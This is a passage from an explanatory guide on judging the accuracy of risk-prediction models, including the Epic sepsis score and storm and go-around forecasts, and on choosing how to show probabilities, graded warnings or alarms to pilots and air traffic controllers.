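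A model that gave every route 14% would be calibrated, because it would match the overall frequency here, but it couldn't help a pilot choose between two routes. The analyst therefore also measures discrimination, which is how well the model gives higher figures to the cases that become events. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen route that met hazardous weather had a higher figure than a randomly chosen route that did not, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the routes apart and 1 for one that always ranks them correctly. Calculated from only the four groups in the table, it is about 0.78.

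The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the patients at highest risk would then appear to be safe. A vendor who reports only an AUROC has therefore not shown that about 37% of patients with a displayed risk of 37% go on to have the predicted event.

### Reading a Brier score against the base rate

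The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability *p* and its outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, but how low it should be depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that become events. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forecaster always says 10%. In every 100 cases, the 10 events contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each and the other 90 cases contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each. The total is 9, so the Brier score is 0.09. The forecaster gets this seemingly excellent score without distinguishing higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones.

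The skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a reference forecast, usually one that always states the base rate:

Skill = 1 − BS/BS(reference)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. Parmar and Thomas designed half of their routes to meet a storm, so a constant forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. They gave different groups of students storm figures with different Brier scores, and the table below shows two of these.

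| Forecast | Base rate | Brier score | Reference score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Moderately accurate storm figure | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Least accurate storm figure | 50% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| A figure with the same 0.18 on ordinary flights | 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 | −1 |

Parmar and Thomas chose the accuracy of their weakest figure to match current weather forecasting. The last row shows why a buyer should not use 0.18 as a benchmark for real flights. If only one route in ten meets a storm, a model with that score does worse than a forecast of 10% for every route.

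A low Brier score does not prove good calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated a model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points, more than doubling the average predicted risk. It still scored better (0.064) than a model that gave each person's exact probability of being a smoker (0.168), because only 7% of people had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked.

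The Brier score also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though operators may not. In another of Hoessly's examples, the true chance of an event is 10%. A model that predicts 0% has an expected score of 0.10, and one that predicts 25% has a worse expected score of 0.1125. Many pilots would prefer the second model. The Brier score is most useful for comparing two models on the same cases, with a calibration table to show where each model's predictions are too high or too low. For the 4,000 invented routes, the model's Brier score is about 0.10, against 0.12 for always predicting the base rate, so its skill is only 0.15.

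### Conditions in which the average misleads

The 1,000 routes with a stated risk of 10% to 30% looked perfectly calibrated, as 200 of them met hazardous weather. Splitting them by the type of weather could give a different picture:

| Conditions | Routes | Average stated risk | Met hazardous weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established storms | 900 | 20% | 150 (17%) |
| New storms forming | 100 | 20% | 50 (50%) |
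| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 (20%) |

The model slightly overstates the risk on most evenings and badly understates it when new storms are forming. A pilot who acts only when the figure reaches 30% would continue on all 100 of those routes, and half would meet hazardous weather. On these evenings, many aircraft may also be changing course and the radio may be busy, which leaves the pilot less time to question the figure.

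Analysts should split the results by conditions that could affect the model or the operator, such as type of storm, hospital unit, age of the data and workload. They should choose the splits in advance, because if they search through enough groups, some will look bad by chance. They may need months of extra data to check a rare condition.

Dutta and colleagues found that the model performed very differently across the hospital. For sepsis within eight hours of a score, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over the whole hospital stay, it fell from 0.95 for patients whom triage nurses had rated "less urgent" to 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention. Dutta and colleagues attribute the differences between units to the patients, because nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill and the model has less to distinguish them by.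 That may be a limit of the task rather than a fault in the model, but the score still helps intensive care staff less.

### When operators change the record

When operators prevent a predicted event, the prediction looks false. Suppose 100 flights each have an accurately estimated 37% risk of encountering a storm. If 80 of them divert and avoid the storms, a log may show only about 7 encounters, rather than the 37 expected without diversions. Leaving out the diverted flights doesn't fully solve the problem, because the pilots who continued may have seen a gap in the storms that the model missed.

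A better solution is available for storms because an aircraft does not change the weather. The analyst can use later radar images to check whether the aircraft would have met a storm on the route it abandoned. Nobody can check in this way what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that when clinicians act to prevent a predicted event, they also change the outcomes later used to judge the model.

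Interventions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition, and the prediction then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues studied the four health systems after the new model had gone live, and they acknowledge that this effect may have inflated its measured accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates compared with earlier ones, which makes a large effect less likely.

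A silent trial removes the effect of the alerts, but doctors still act on their own suspicions, and the model's scores may reflect those actions. Dutta and colleagues tested for this by keeping only the scores from before certain orders. For the research definition, leaving out scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Leaving out scores after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent predictive accuracy probably came from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis.

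### How the Epic sepsis score has performed

Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model was partly predicting what clinicians had already noticed.

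Later checks agreed with the lower number. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites for the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one included study, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Three evaluations appeared in 2026. The third, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), used 31,951 hospitalisations to test the version without local retraining.

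| Evaluation | Version | AUROC per patient | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained locally | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, not retrained | 0.86 | 14.5% |

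All the percentages for the 2026 evaluations use a threshold that catches about 60% of sepsis cases. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both versions scored patients at the same four health systems. The new version did better at all four, but about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

The table counts each patient once, which makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. A nurse cannot know in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis, so they also went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. With this hourly method, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62,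 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

Other evaluations that counted individual scores found smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour one. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. So may the method used by Tuttle and colleagues, who calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Most sepsis began early in the stay, so giving new arrivals higher scores would raise an AUROC pooled across all hours, but it doesn't raise the hourly average.

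The Epic score is also not yet a risk figure. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 5 percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of the patients developed sepsis.

### Recalibration and drift

If the figures are in the right order but too high or too low, the analyst can recalibrate them. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local cases:

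log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the original probability and *q* is the corrected one. Changing *a* moves all the probabilities up or down, and a *b* below 1 pulls extreme ones towards the middle. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. With *b* fixed at 1, they estimated *a* to be 0.81, which would turn a stated 20% into 36%.

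Recalibration of this kind leaves the patients in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. It also cannot fix the storm model's failure with new storms, because two routes with a stated 20% will get the same corrected figure even if one faces established storms and the other faces new ones. The developers would have to recalibrate separately for each condition or build a model that distinguishes between the two kinds of storm. The analyst should then test the new figures on cases not used in the correction.

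A model's accuracy can also drift as patients, equipment or working practices change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Within about three weeks of the first case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker on average. A hospital that was already tracking outcomes could have checked whether they were correct.

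Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and found no drift during their study. But weekly AUROCs could miss a calibration problem. If the event became half as common and the model did not adjust, its figures would be about twice as high as they should be, while the AUROC might not change. An example plan in *SMART* (2026), a template for documenting clinical AI, calls for a review of both calibration and AUROC every quarter, and for a new validation if the base rate shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes checking accuracy as each new case comes in. But most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026).

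### What to tell operators about accuracy

Operators don't need the AUROC or the Brier score. They need to know how often the figure has been right, what it misses and where it does worst, in counts from their own site. For a hospital like those that Tuttle and colleagues studied, with an alert at a score of 25, the statement could read:

> We checked this score on 31,951 hospital stays and emergency visits from August to October 2024. It flagged about 4,480 of them, and 650 of those patients, about 1 in 7, developed sepsis. At any given moment, about 1 alert in 25 was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The score gave no warning before 399 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. Among patients under 34, it gave no warning before 35 of 54 cases, so a low score does not rule out sepsis.

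A risk figure needs counts for different levels of risk, because the pilot sees a probability rather than an alert. Using the invented results for the storm display, the statement could read:

> We checked this figure on 4,000 routes last year. Of 1,000 routes showing 10% to 30%, 200 came within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather. On evenings when new storms were forming, 50 out of 100 such routes did, so these figures are too low on those evenings. The 200 routes showing more than 50% averaged 70%, but only 104 of them met hazardous weather, so those figures were too high.

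## Choosing between a number, a graded warning and an alarm

Once a risk figure has passed its accuracy checks, designers have to decide how to show it on screen. The storm display could present its 37% in at least six ways.

| Form | What the pilot sees | Who decides when to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 37% | The pilot |
| **Frequency** | 37 in 100 flights like this one | The pilot |
| **Words** | "Storm possible" | The pilot, who also has to guess what "possible" means |
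| **Colour scale** | The route drawn in yellow | The pilot, though the designers chose where yellow begins |
| **Graded warning** | "Caution", the middle of three levels | The designers set the levels, and a procedure or the pilot attaches an action to each |
| **Single alarm** | A tone and the word "STORM", or nothing | The designers |

The display format determines who sets the risk threshold for action. A percentage lets each pilot decide when to act, while a single alarm set at 20% applies a threshold the designers chose. A pilot who hears no alarm can't tell a 19% risk from a 1% risk.

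### Percentages, frequencies and words

The same cumulative risk can be stated as a 37% chance of meeting a storm at least once or a 63% chance of never meeting one. People don't easily convert one to the other, and nobody in Doyle's studies of cumulative risk did so. A display should therefore do the conversion and always use the same wording. If one screen gives the chance of an encounter and another gives the chance of staying clear, a pilot who mixes them up will read a 10% risk as 90%.

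Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people understand "37%" better than "37 in 100". The best-known case for frequencies is Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave people problems such as working out the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease, given how common the disease is and how often the test errs. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when the problems used counts of patients.

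Joslyn and Nichols (2009) found in *Probability or Frequency?* that non-experts understood a forecast of strong wind better when its probability was given as a percentage than as a frequency.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants had to combine several numbers, and counts make that arithmetic easier. A forecast and the storm display both give the combined result, so a percentage seems the better choice for the screen. Counts are more useful in training and in statements of accuracy, where operators need to work out how many false alerts to expect.

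Another advantage of frequencies is that a designer who writes "37 in 100" has to say 100 of what, which a percentage can hide. In *Exploring General Aviation Pilots’ Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, Knecht (2019) explains that the "chance of rain" in a US forecast is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area, multiplied by the share of the area that would get wet. A 40% chance can therefore mean certain rain over 40% of the area or a 40% chance of rain over all of it. Putting the event and time horizon beside a percentage avoids this problem and takes less space than a frequency.

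Words take even less space but are less exact. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers of its sentences took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Words work well for naming the event, such as "storm" or "go-around", but badly for conveying its probability.

### Why familiar colours can override the numbers

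Pilots can read a colour scale at a glance, but the colours already have meanings for them. Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *Pilots’ Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients*, tested this on paper with 30 general aviation pilots from a flight school, with a median age of 24 and a median of 475 flight hours. Each pilot saw three maps with patches of bad weather between a departure point and a destination. The patches went from light green at the edges to dark red in the middle, and a legend gave the odds of "significant damage to your aircraft" in each colour.

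The pilots drew two routes on each map. For the first, fuel was at its normal price and they were in no hurry. For the second, fuel cost twice as much and they were late for something important. All three maps had the same shapes and colours, and only the odds in the legend changed. The white area around the weather always had odds of 1 in 10,000.

| Map | Odds in light green | Average highest risk accepted, no hurry | Average highest risk accepted, late |
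|---|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 1 in 512 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 300 |
| **Medium risk** | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 1,850 | 1 in 920 |
| **Low risk** | 1 in 12,800 | 1 in 3,030 | 1 in 1,470 |

The pilots flew somewhat longer routes on the high-risk map, but still accepted three to five times as much risk there as on the low-risk map. A pilot with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 1,000, would have stayed further from the weather on the high-risk map and accepted about the same risk on all three maps. Only one pilot wrote down a limit, which was 1 in 100. Five flew through green every time, whatever risk it represented. On the low-risk map, several pilots flew longer routes to avoid light green, although it was safer than the white area.

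Knecht and Frazier conclude that many of the pilots understood relative risk (red is worse than yellow) but not absolute risk. That is a fair reading, but the legend was harder to use than most risk figures would be. It gave seven or eight odds at once without a time period, so a pilot who crossed one mile of green faced the same stated odds as one who crossed fifty. Knecht and Frazier left out the time period because they thought it would confuse people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against giving familiar colours new meanings than against showing pilots a single percentage. The students in Parmar and Thomas's experiment, who saw one percentage for a whole route, made better decisions with it.

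Knecht points out another problem with probability maps. They shade every place that a storm reaches in any of the simulated futures, so the shaded area is always larger than the storm in any one of them. Pilots who steer around the outer edge may make a long detour to avoid a very small risk. When Knecht showed 18 general aviation pilots three kinds of moving weather map, they preferred the two with a forecast to the one with only past radar. They thought the probability forecast would keep them safer than a forecast from a single model run, but the difference was not statistically significant, and opinions varied widely.

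### Graded alarms

With a single alarm, the designer must trade missed events against false alarms. If false alarms are common, operators start to ignore the alarm, or check every alert and neglect their other work. A graded alarm sorts alerts by how likely they are to be right, for example amber for "possible" and red for "probable".

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a graded alarm with a single alarm in a laboratory study where participants responded to alarms while doing a second task. Those with the graded alarm trusted it more, followed it more often and did better on both tasks. Some participants could also check an alarm against the raw data. This improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but it worsened their performance on the second task only when they had the single alarm, probably because people with the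 graded alarm could check only the uncertain alerts.

The experiment supports graded alarms for operators who have several things to do at once, as long as they have time to check something. It doesn't show where the boundary between amber and red should be. To set that boundary, the designer needs to know the drawbacks of each action and what it prevents.

### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose that acting costs *C*, and that it prevents a loss *L* if the event was going to happen. The probability of the event is *p*. There are four possible outcomes:

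| | Event was going to happen (*p*) | Event was not going to happen (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | *C* | *C* |
| **Do not act** | *L* | 0 |

Acting costs *C* either way. Not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *C*/*L*

Suppose a diversion costs $600 in fuel and time, and meeting a storm costs $3,000 on average in inspections, repairs and injuries. The pilot should divert if the chance of meeting a storm is above a threshold of 600/3,000, or 20%. So the pilot should divert at 37%, where continuing has an expected cost of $1,110, but carry on at 10%, where the expected cost is $300.

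The threshold depends heavily on the average loss, *L*, which is hard to estimate when lives are at stake. If *L* were $60,000, the threshold would be 1%, and a pilot who followed it would divert on most nights with any storms in the area.

The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- **Acting prevents the whole loss.** If a diversion prevented only half of the $3,000 loss, *L* would be $1,500 and the threshold would rise to 40%.
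- **Acting costs the same whether or not the event was coming.** If it doesn't, the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *G*), where *F* is the cost of acting needlessly and *G* is the net gain from acting when the event was coming. In the first example, *F* is $600 and *G* is $2,400, which again gives 20%.
- **The figure is calibrated near the threshold.** An error there can change the decision.
- **The pilot has to decide now.** If a better forecast is due in ten minutes and the pilot could still turn then, waiting may be better than either option.
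- **Only the average cost matters.** This is reasonable for an airline with thousands of flights, but less so for a private pilot, who can't average out a fatal crash.

The same risk can justify one action but not another. Asking a controller for the latest weather takes perhaps $30 worth of the pilot's attention. If it helped prevent the same $3,000 loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above 1%. Each level of a graded warning can therefore begin at the threshold for a particular action, with precautions that take little effort at the lower levels. This is a firmer basis for the levels than a designer's sense of what counts as "high".

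### Who should set the threshold

Operators know the situation best, which is a reason to let them set the threshold, but Knecht and Frazier's study gives reason for doubt. In 95 of its 180 paper flights, pilots accepted more risk than national policy goals allow. The comparison is rough, because Knecht and Frazier counted every flight whose highest risk exceeded 1 in 10,000, the odds they had assigned to the white area. Pilots exceeded this cutoff by entering any coloured area on two of the maps, and any area except light green on the third. The cutoff is also much looser than the actual policy limit, which is an accident rate per flight hour. Knecht and Frazier attribute most of the apparent risk tolerance to pilots misunderstanding the odds. The pilots were also in no physical danger, which may have made them more willing to accept risk.

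The effect of being late is more relevant to who should set the threshold. When fuel cost twice as much and the pilots were in a hurry, the average risk they accepted doubled or tripled. The cost-loss rule recommends roughly the same change, because doubling *C* doubles *p*\*, so the pilots may have been weighing costs sensibly. But a missed engagement affects the pilot, while a crash also harms passengers and people on the ground. A pilot who sets the threshold during the flight will tend to factor in whatever is pressing at the time.

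This favours a threshold that the organisation sets in advance, with operators and safety staff helping to estimate the costs. The threshold should be the highest risk an operator may accept without giving a reason. Operators should be free to act at a lower risk, because they may know something the model leaves out, such as new storms building ahead. The organisation also needs to revisit the threshold when costs change. For example, a diversion is more expensive when the nearest open airport is 200 miles away.

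Another benefit of a common threshold is that two operators with the same figure will do the same thing. This matters a great deal in air traffic control, because each controller has to anticipate what the next one will do.

### What controllers wanted from a go-around prediction

SafeOPS, a European research project, had to choose how to present a model-derived probability to tower controllers. Its model predicts go-arounds (aborted landings). A go-around can be awkward for a controller who has just cleared another aircraft to take off from the same runway, because the two aircraft may climb into the same airspace. The crew going around are busy flying and may not report it for tens of seconds.

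For *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, Humm and Abate (2022) interviewed nine controllers for four hours each. The controllers watched animations of a radar screen on which an aircraft changed colour when the model predicted a go-around, with the probability shown as a percentage beside its call sign.

Humm and Abate write that the controllers found the percentage hard to understand. By their own count, only two of the nine said so, and two said they understood it. The objections to having it on the screen were more widespread:

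- Six of the nine decided that they would rather have only a warning above some level, typically 90% or higher.
- Four thought that they might misread the number as part of the call sign.
- Eight wanted as little information on the screen as possible, and no feedback or recommendations.

The controllers also wanted to know where the number came from, though not necessarily from the display. Seven wanted an official document explaining the colours and the system's limits, and seven said that how often they used the system would depend on its reliability. One controller liked being able to watch the percentage rise or fall, which is an advantage of showing a number. But most of the others said they would look at an aircraft's label for a few seconds and would not remember the last value.

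Humm and Abate recommend showing only highly likely go-arounds, with a colour and the letters "GA" instead of a percentage. They advise designers to keep red, yellow and green for danger, caution and normal, and to use at most six colours with a fixed meaning. The letters matter because colour alone may not be enough. They cite evidence that controllers under high workload can miss the existing conflict alert, a small blinking red tag.

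The interviews are good evidence of what these controllers liked, but none of the controllers had used a working system. Their accounts of what they would do also fit poorly with a 90% alert level. Humm and Abate asked how they would respond if the model gave a probability near 100%, and then if it gave 50% or less. In both cases, the controllers would probably hold the departing aircraft on the ground, except in good visibility with two aircraft of similar weight, when they might let it go and watch closely. If a controller would hold a departure at 50%, an alert that appears only at 90% comes too late in some cases where that controller would want to act.

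Perhaps the controllers didn't want to know about a 50% risk because they would then have to act on it. Holding departures delays traffic, but a controller who ignored a displayed warning before a near miss would have to explain why. This is a guess, but it would be worth asking the controllers about it before relying on their 90% preference.

### What the alerts catch and miss

Humm and Abate report how accurately the model predicted go-arounds at two airports when the aircraft was 4 nautical miles from the runway. At Airport 1, about 90% of the approaches it flagged were go-arounds (precision 0.8974), and it flagged about 43% of all go-arounds (recall 0.4281).

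About 35 in 10,000 approaches end in a go-around. The model flags 43% of these, or 15, and misses the other 20. 90% of its alerts are correct, so it raises about 17 in total, including 2 for aircraft that land normally.

| Airport 1, per 10,000 approaches | Go-around | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| **No alert** | 20 | 9,963 | 9,983 |
| **Total** | 35 | 9,965 | 10,000 |

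An alert raises the chance of a go-around from 0.35% to about 90%. Without an alert, the chance falls only to 0.20%, because 20 of the 9,983 approaches without one still end in a go-around. That drop would change a controller's decision only if the threshold for acting lay between 0.20% and 0.35%. Controllers already clear departures at a risk of 0.35%, so their threshold must be higher, and the absence of an alert should not change what they do.

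At Airport 2 the model misses even more. It flags about 7 of the 35 go-arounds, and the absence of an alert lowers the chance of a go-around only to 0.28%. Humm and Abate's summary gives one missed go-around for every eight flagged, but their tables give about 11 missed for every eight flagged at Airport 1 and 29 at Airport 2. The figure of about eight to one is actually the ratio of correct alerts to false ones at Airport 1.

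A controller who has seen nine alerts in ten come true could easily make the mistake of assuming that the model is also right when it shows no alert. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, warn that controllers must not treat the absence of an alert as a prediction of a landing, or use it in deciding on line-up and take-off clearances. Training would have to repeat this warning, because the screen can't show it. Beller and colleagues' data include about 585 approaches a day at Airport 1, so the whole airport would get about one alert a day, and a controller could work many shifts without seeing one.

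Earlier alerts are more useful but harder to produce. All nine controllers wanted the prediction as soon as possible, ideally when the aircraft is 8 to 10 nautical miles out. Beller and colleagues report results for a later version of the model at four distances:

| Distance from the runway | Go-arounds flagged, Airport 1 | Go-arounds flagged, Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **2 nautical miles** | 40% | 34% |
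| **4 nautical miles** | 25% | 21% |
| **6 nautical miles** | 21% | 8% |
| **8 nautical miles** | 15% | 5% |

The team tuned the model for high precision because controllers wanted no nuisance alerts. The controllers were less worried about go-arounds the model failed to predict, since they already handle go-arounds without a warning.

### What the alerts did in a simulation

Five controllers then tried the alerts in a simulation in the summer of 2022. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, by Beller, Özer and colleagues, describes a laptop version of the radar at Munich. In the scenario, one runway handles both landings and take-offs, visibility is poor, and arrivals are 5 nautical miles apart. One aircraft is waiting to take off between two arrivals. The next arrival either lands or goes around at 0.9 nautical miles from the runway. If it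 goes around, its standard climb-out route conflicts with the departure's route.

The aircraft turned red on the screen at 2, 4 or 6 nautical miles. At the simulated approach speed, this gave the controller about 30, 80 or 135 seconds before the go-around. Some alerts were true and some false. The researchers compared each with the same situation without an alert. They measured workload by counting the controller's instructions and coordination calls, and safety by how close the two aircraft came.

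| Scenario | Controller's actions | Closest distance between aircraft | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go-around, no alert** | 6 | 3.6 km | Departure uses its gap |
| **True alert at 2 nautical miles** | 6 | 3.8 km | Same |
| **True alert at 4 nautical miles** | 4 | 4.5 km | Same |
| **True alert at 6 nautical miles** | 5 | 5.5 km | Departure loses its gap |
| **Landing, no alert** | 3 | Does not apply | Both aircraft use the runway as planned |
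| **False alert at 2 nautical miles** | 3 | Does not apply | Same |
| **False alert at 4 nautical miles** | 4 | 4.5 km | Arrival has to go around and try again |
| **False alert at 6 nautical miles** | 3 | Does not apply | Departure loses its gap |

The alert at 2 nautical miles came too late, because the controllers had already cleared the departure for take-off. When the alert came at 4 nautical miles, the departure was on the runway but had not been cleared. The controllers kept it there and ordered the arrival to go around because the runway was blocked. When the alert came at 6 nautical miles, they kept the departure off the runway and let the arrival continue.

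True alerts at 4 and 6 nautical miles made the situation safer. Without an alert, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other horizontally while less than 300 metres apart in height, where the rules require 3 nautical miles. With an alert, they stayed more than 1,000 metres apart in height whenever they were close horizontally. Once both aircraft were in the air, the controller needed to take one action instead of three, which reduced the workload at the busiest moment.

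False alerts delayed traffic but did not bring the aircraft too close together. At 4 nautical miles, a false alert also required one extra action from the controller. Since 87% of the alerts at that distance are true, the average alert saves about 1.6 actions, which adds up to about 11 of the more than 30,000 actions over 10,000 approaches. Any workload benefit is therefore limited to a few difficult minutes and would not show up in a shift's average.

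These results show what controllers can do with an alert, but are much weaker evidence of what they would do in a real tower. The five controllers knew beforehand whether a go-around was coming, so they could not be surprised by the alert, miss it or misjudge it. Counting actions is also a crude measure of workload, because it gives a routine landing clearance the same weight as an urgent turn. It leaves out the pilots' workload too, although a go-around is one of the busiest phases of a flight for the crew, and a false alert at 4 nautical miles causes one that would not otherwise have happened.

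The airport's log would also count that false alert as a success, because the controller ordered the go-around that the model had predicted.

### Few certain alerts or many uncertain ones

Beller and colleagues suggest that a cost-benefit analysis could set the minimum precision for such a system. The cost-loss rule does this, but it applies to the least certain alert, while precision is an average over all alerts. Alerts that are right 90% of the time overall can include some that are right only half the time.

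At 6 nautical miles, holding the departure loses one gap in the traffic whether or not the arrival goes around, so the alert threshold can be set directly at *C*/*L*. A 90% threshold would be right only if losing a gap were 90% as bad as the conflict that holding prevents, and few controllers would agree that it is. If the conflict is ten times as bad as the lost gap, the threshold is 10%.

At 4 nautical miles, a true alert adds almost no disruption to traffic, because the arrival would have gone around anyway, so the other formula, *F*/(*F* + *G*), applies. A threshold of 10% would mean accepting up to nine needless go-arounds to prevent one conflict.

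The designers' choice of few, nearly certain alerts therefore looks too cautious by the cost-loss rule alone. But the rule assumes that controllers act on every alert, and they could stop doing so after a long run of false alarms. To illustrate with the 17 alerts at Airport 1, suppose that every arrival has a departure waiting on a conflicting route, that holding a departure costs 1 unit, and that a conflict costs 10. Suppose also that lowering the alert level from 90% to 10% would add 50 alerts, of which 10 would be true. The last number is invented, because the SafeOPS results give only one alert level for each distance.

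| Design | Alerts acted on | Go-arounds caught | Cost of holding | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearly certain alerts only** | 17 | 15 | 17 | 150 | 133 |
| **One alarm for everything above 10%** | 67 | 25 | 67 | 250 | 183 |
| **Two levels, with controllers acting on half of the lower one** | 42 | 20 | 42 | 200 | 158 |

The single alarm at 10% has the highest calculated benefit, but 42 of its 67 alerts are false. If controllers came to ignore more than about a quarter of all its alerts, true and false alike, its benefit would fall below 133, the benefit of the nearly certain alerts. With two levels, controllers can become sceptical of amber alerts without losing trust in red ones. The two-level design has a greater benefit than the nearly certain alerts even if controllers ignore half of the amber ones. This agrees with Wiczorek and Manzey's laboratory findings.

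The calculation leaves out the attention that each alert takes, even when the controller does nothing about it. In a busy tower, that could cancel the advantage of the lower level. The result also depends on how much worse a conflict is than a lost gap. If it were only twice as bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the 50 extra alerts would cause a loss of 50 units to prevent a loss of 20, so the design with few, certain alerts would be better.

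Missed go-arounds were acceptable in SafeOPS because controllers have a working procedure for unannounced ones. A hospital ward may have no equivalent backup when an alert misses a deteriorating patient. If nobody would otherwise look at the patient for four hours, an alert that catches 80% of deteriorations with 20% precision could be a better choice than one that catches 43% with 90% precision, provided that the response takes little work, such as a nurse taking another set of readings.

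### Which form suits which task

| Form | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| **Single alarm** | Seconds to respond, one obvious action, a threshold agreed in advance, and a safe fallback when the alarm misses an event |
| **Graded warning** | Several actions with different costs, other tasks going on, and time to check the uncertain cases |
| **Percentage** | Minutes to decide, a choice between options, and costs that vary from case to case |
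| **Frequency** | Training and statements of accuracy |
| **Colour scale** | A choice between places on a map, with colours that keep their usual meanings and fixed boundaries |
| **Words** | Naming the event or the action |

Based on these conditions, a pilot choosing between two routes half an hour ahead should get percentages, because the drawbacks of a detour depend on fuel, passengers and the next airport, which no designer can know in advance. A tower controller with 80 seconds to respond should get an alert that leads to one agreed action. If the controller needs to act at a probability well below near certainty, a second, quieter alert level is worth testing.

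Digits that can't change an operator's decision clutter the display. Humm and Abate ask what 80% would mean on a controller's display compared with 85%. If the controller would take the same action for both, the display could round to the nearest 10%, except near the action threshold, where rounding might move a figure across it.

A display can also combine forms. Seven of the nine SafeOPS controllers were willing to have extra details, such as weather or the stability of the approach, if these appeared only on request. The percentage could be shown the same way, so that the controller who wanted to watch it rise and fall could call it up and the others would see only the letters "GA".

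## Deciding which reasons and confidence information to show

A pilot who asks for an explanation of a 37% storm risk could want any of four things. Here is an invented answer to each.

| Question | Answer for the 37% figure |
|---|---|
| **How does the model work?** | It moves the storms on the latest radar image forward in 1,000 different ways and counts how often the aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles of one. |
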